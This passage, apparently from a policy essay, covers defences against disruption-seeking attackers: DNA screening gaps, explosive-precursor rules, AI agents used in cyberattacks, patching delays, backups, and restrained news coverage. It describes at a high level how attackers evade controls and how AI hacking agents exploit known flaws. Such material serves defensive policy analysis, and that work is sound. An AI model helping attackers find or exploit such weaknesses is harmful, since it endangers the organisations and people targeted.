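Screening DNA orders has gaps that better software alone cannot close. Some companies do not screen, and an attacker who splits an order among several suppliers may leave each with too little of the sequence to recognise. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so the manufacturers have to build screening into the machines.

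Ingredients for explosives are harder to control because many have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning and hairdressing. The European Union bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, and since 2021 it has required sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The US federal government has not regulated most such sales to the public.

These limits make some bombs harder to build, but attackers have found ways around them. When the authorities restricted concentrated fertiliser in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, the IRA learned to use weaker kinds. Before the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, the bomber and his brother persuaded acquaintances to buy chemicals for them. The soldier in Las Vegas used fireworks and fuel. In most countries, bombings are too rare for anyone to measure how many the limits have prevented.

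The duty to report suspicious purchases may matter more as chatbots improve. Alexe points out that investigators have traditionally watched for visible signs, such as unusual chemical orders, while research with a chatbot can be almost invisible. If someone plans alone with a model on their own computer, a purchase might be the first step anyone else could notice.

### Good practice against AI-assisted hacking

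Removing the weaknesses that attackers use is cybersecurity's equivalent of controlling materials. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that the attackers used AI agents that security teams had originally built to test their own defences. The agents were faster than human hackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC judged that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

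When AI agents can search thoroughly for weaknesses with little effort, attackers who don't care which target they hit should benefit most. A thief who wants one company's designs gains nothing from a weakness at another firm, but a vandal can tell an agent to try thousands of organisations and attack any that has left a password exposed. An organisation that fixes its own weaknesses may only send the vandal to someone else. Measures that protect many organisations at once, such as automatic updates, avoid much of this problem.

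The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can detect them fairly easily. The NCSC warns that this could change if someone designs less conspicuous ones.

Good practice includes installing fixes, and AI is greatly increasing their number. The Linux kernel project alone fixed over a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The 588 new flaws that researchers exploited with GPT-6 Cyber amount to more than half of that month's fixes. A well-staffed project may keep up with this many discoveries, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

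A fix also protects only the people who install it. In a steady state, the number of known flaws still open in an organisation is

$$L = \lambda W$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of relevant flaws that come to light each month and $W$ is the average number of months the organisation takes to install a fix. If 100 flaws appear each month and each takes two months to fix, 200 are open at any time. If the number of discoveries triples, 600 will be open unless the organisation cuts its delay from two months to 20 days.

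The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the harm that delays in installing security fixes can cause. It disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, many of which had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. An AI agent can now look for unprotected machines within hours of a fix's release.

By early November, officials had not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws found. But David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

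The NCSC's reassurance about novelty may also soon be out of date. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in all 12 attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The testers had turned off its safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. But the November findings describe attackers with cheap open models, and those models will improve. The NCSC responded to the December results by urging organisations to reassess whether they could withstand an attack.

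### Recovery and the denial of fame

Backups matter more against a disruption-seeker than against a ransomware gang, which usually keeps a key that can unlock the files. When Lapsus$ deleted a government agency's data, the agency could not recover it by paying for a key. At least one copy has to be somewhere an intruder can't reach, because an attacker who controls the network can also delete the backups on it. Backups don't help when an attacker publishes stolen data.

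Emergency medicine also limits the harm from physical attacks, and doctors can treat the injured without knowing the attacker's motive. The bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon killed three people at the scene and injured more than 260 others, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston was unusually well prepared, with medical tents at the finish line and several major hospitals nearby, so other cities should not expect the same result.

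Restrained news coverage can reduce an attacker's reward even when the attack succeeds, as quick repair of vandalism does on Wikipedia. Some of the best evidence comes from reporting on suicide. In 1987, Austrian experts persuaded newspapers to report suicides on the Vienna underground less sensationally, and suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% from the first half of the year to the second.

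The evidence that one mass killing makes another more likely is mixed. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated that each mass killing in the United States raised the chance of another for about 13 days. Three years later, Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found that the clustering of mass killings could be due to chance. Neither study tested what happens when journalists leave out an attacker's name. Reporters can still describe the victims, the warning signs and any official failures, so the public loses little without the name.

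News organisations control less of an attacker's fame than they once did. New Zealand's prime minister refused to say the Christchurch attacker's name, yet extreme-right users still share AI-made pictures of him. Restraint by journalists is most likely to discourage someone who wants national fame, and does much less to discourage someone who wants to impress a small online group that will name him anyway.

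### Cost, delay and ordinary violence

The main objection to these protections is that they are expensive and slow. An AI company can change what its model refuses in days, while replacing a hospital's old computers takes years. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the agency's chief executive blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Organisations have long known about many of these weaknesses, so another warning may not persuade them to pay.

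Spending on protection against disruption-seekers is easier to justify because the same protection works against other dangers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the affected organisations needed the same recovery plans they would have needed after an attack. Suppose that better recovery costs a country 10 units a year and prevents 40% of the harm from every kind of computer failure. If disruption-seekers cause 5 units of harm a year, better recovery prevents only 2 units of that harm, which is less than it costs. But if fixed-goal attackers cause another 15 units and accidents another 20, it prevents 16 units in total, which is more than it costs.

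This reply is weaker for controls on DNA and explosives, which hinder attackers with a fixed goal but do little about accidents. These controls benefit the public mostly by limiting the harm one attacker can do.

AI safeguards offer almost no protection against someone with a kitchen knife or a car. Barriers can keep vehicles out of a busy street, but a driver willing to hit any crowd can find an unprotected one. Trained bystanders and fast ambulances help only after someone is hurt, but they help wherever the attack happens, so they are a better investment than barriers against this kind of attacker.

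Hoaxes need different measures. Police in Seattle let people who fear swatting register their address, so that officers know before they arrive that a call may be false. This could prevent a shooting, but the police still have to respond, and the caller may be satisfied just to see officers at the door. None of these protections would have done much about the most common harm in the Com's arrest records, the blackmail of children into sexual acts and self-harm, because that crime doesn't require scarce materials or software flaws and can't be undone with a backup.
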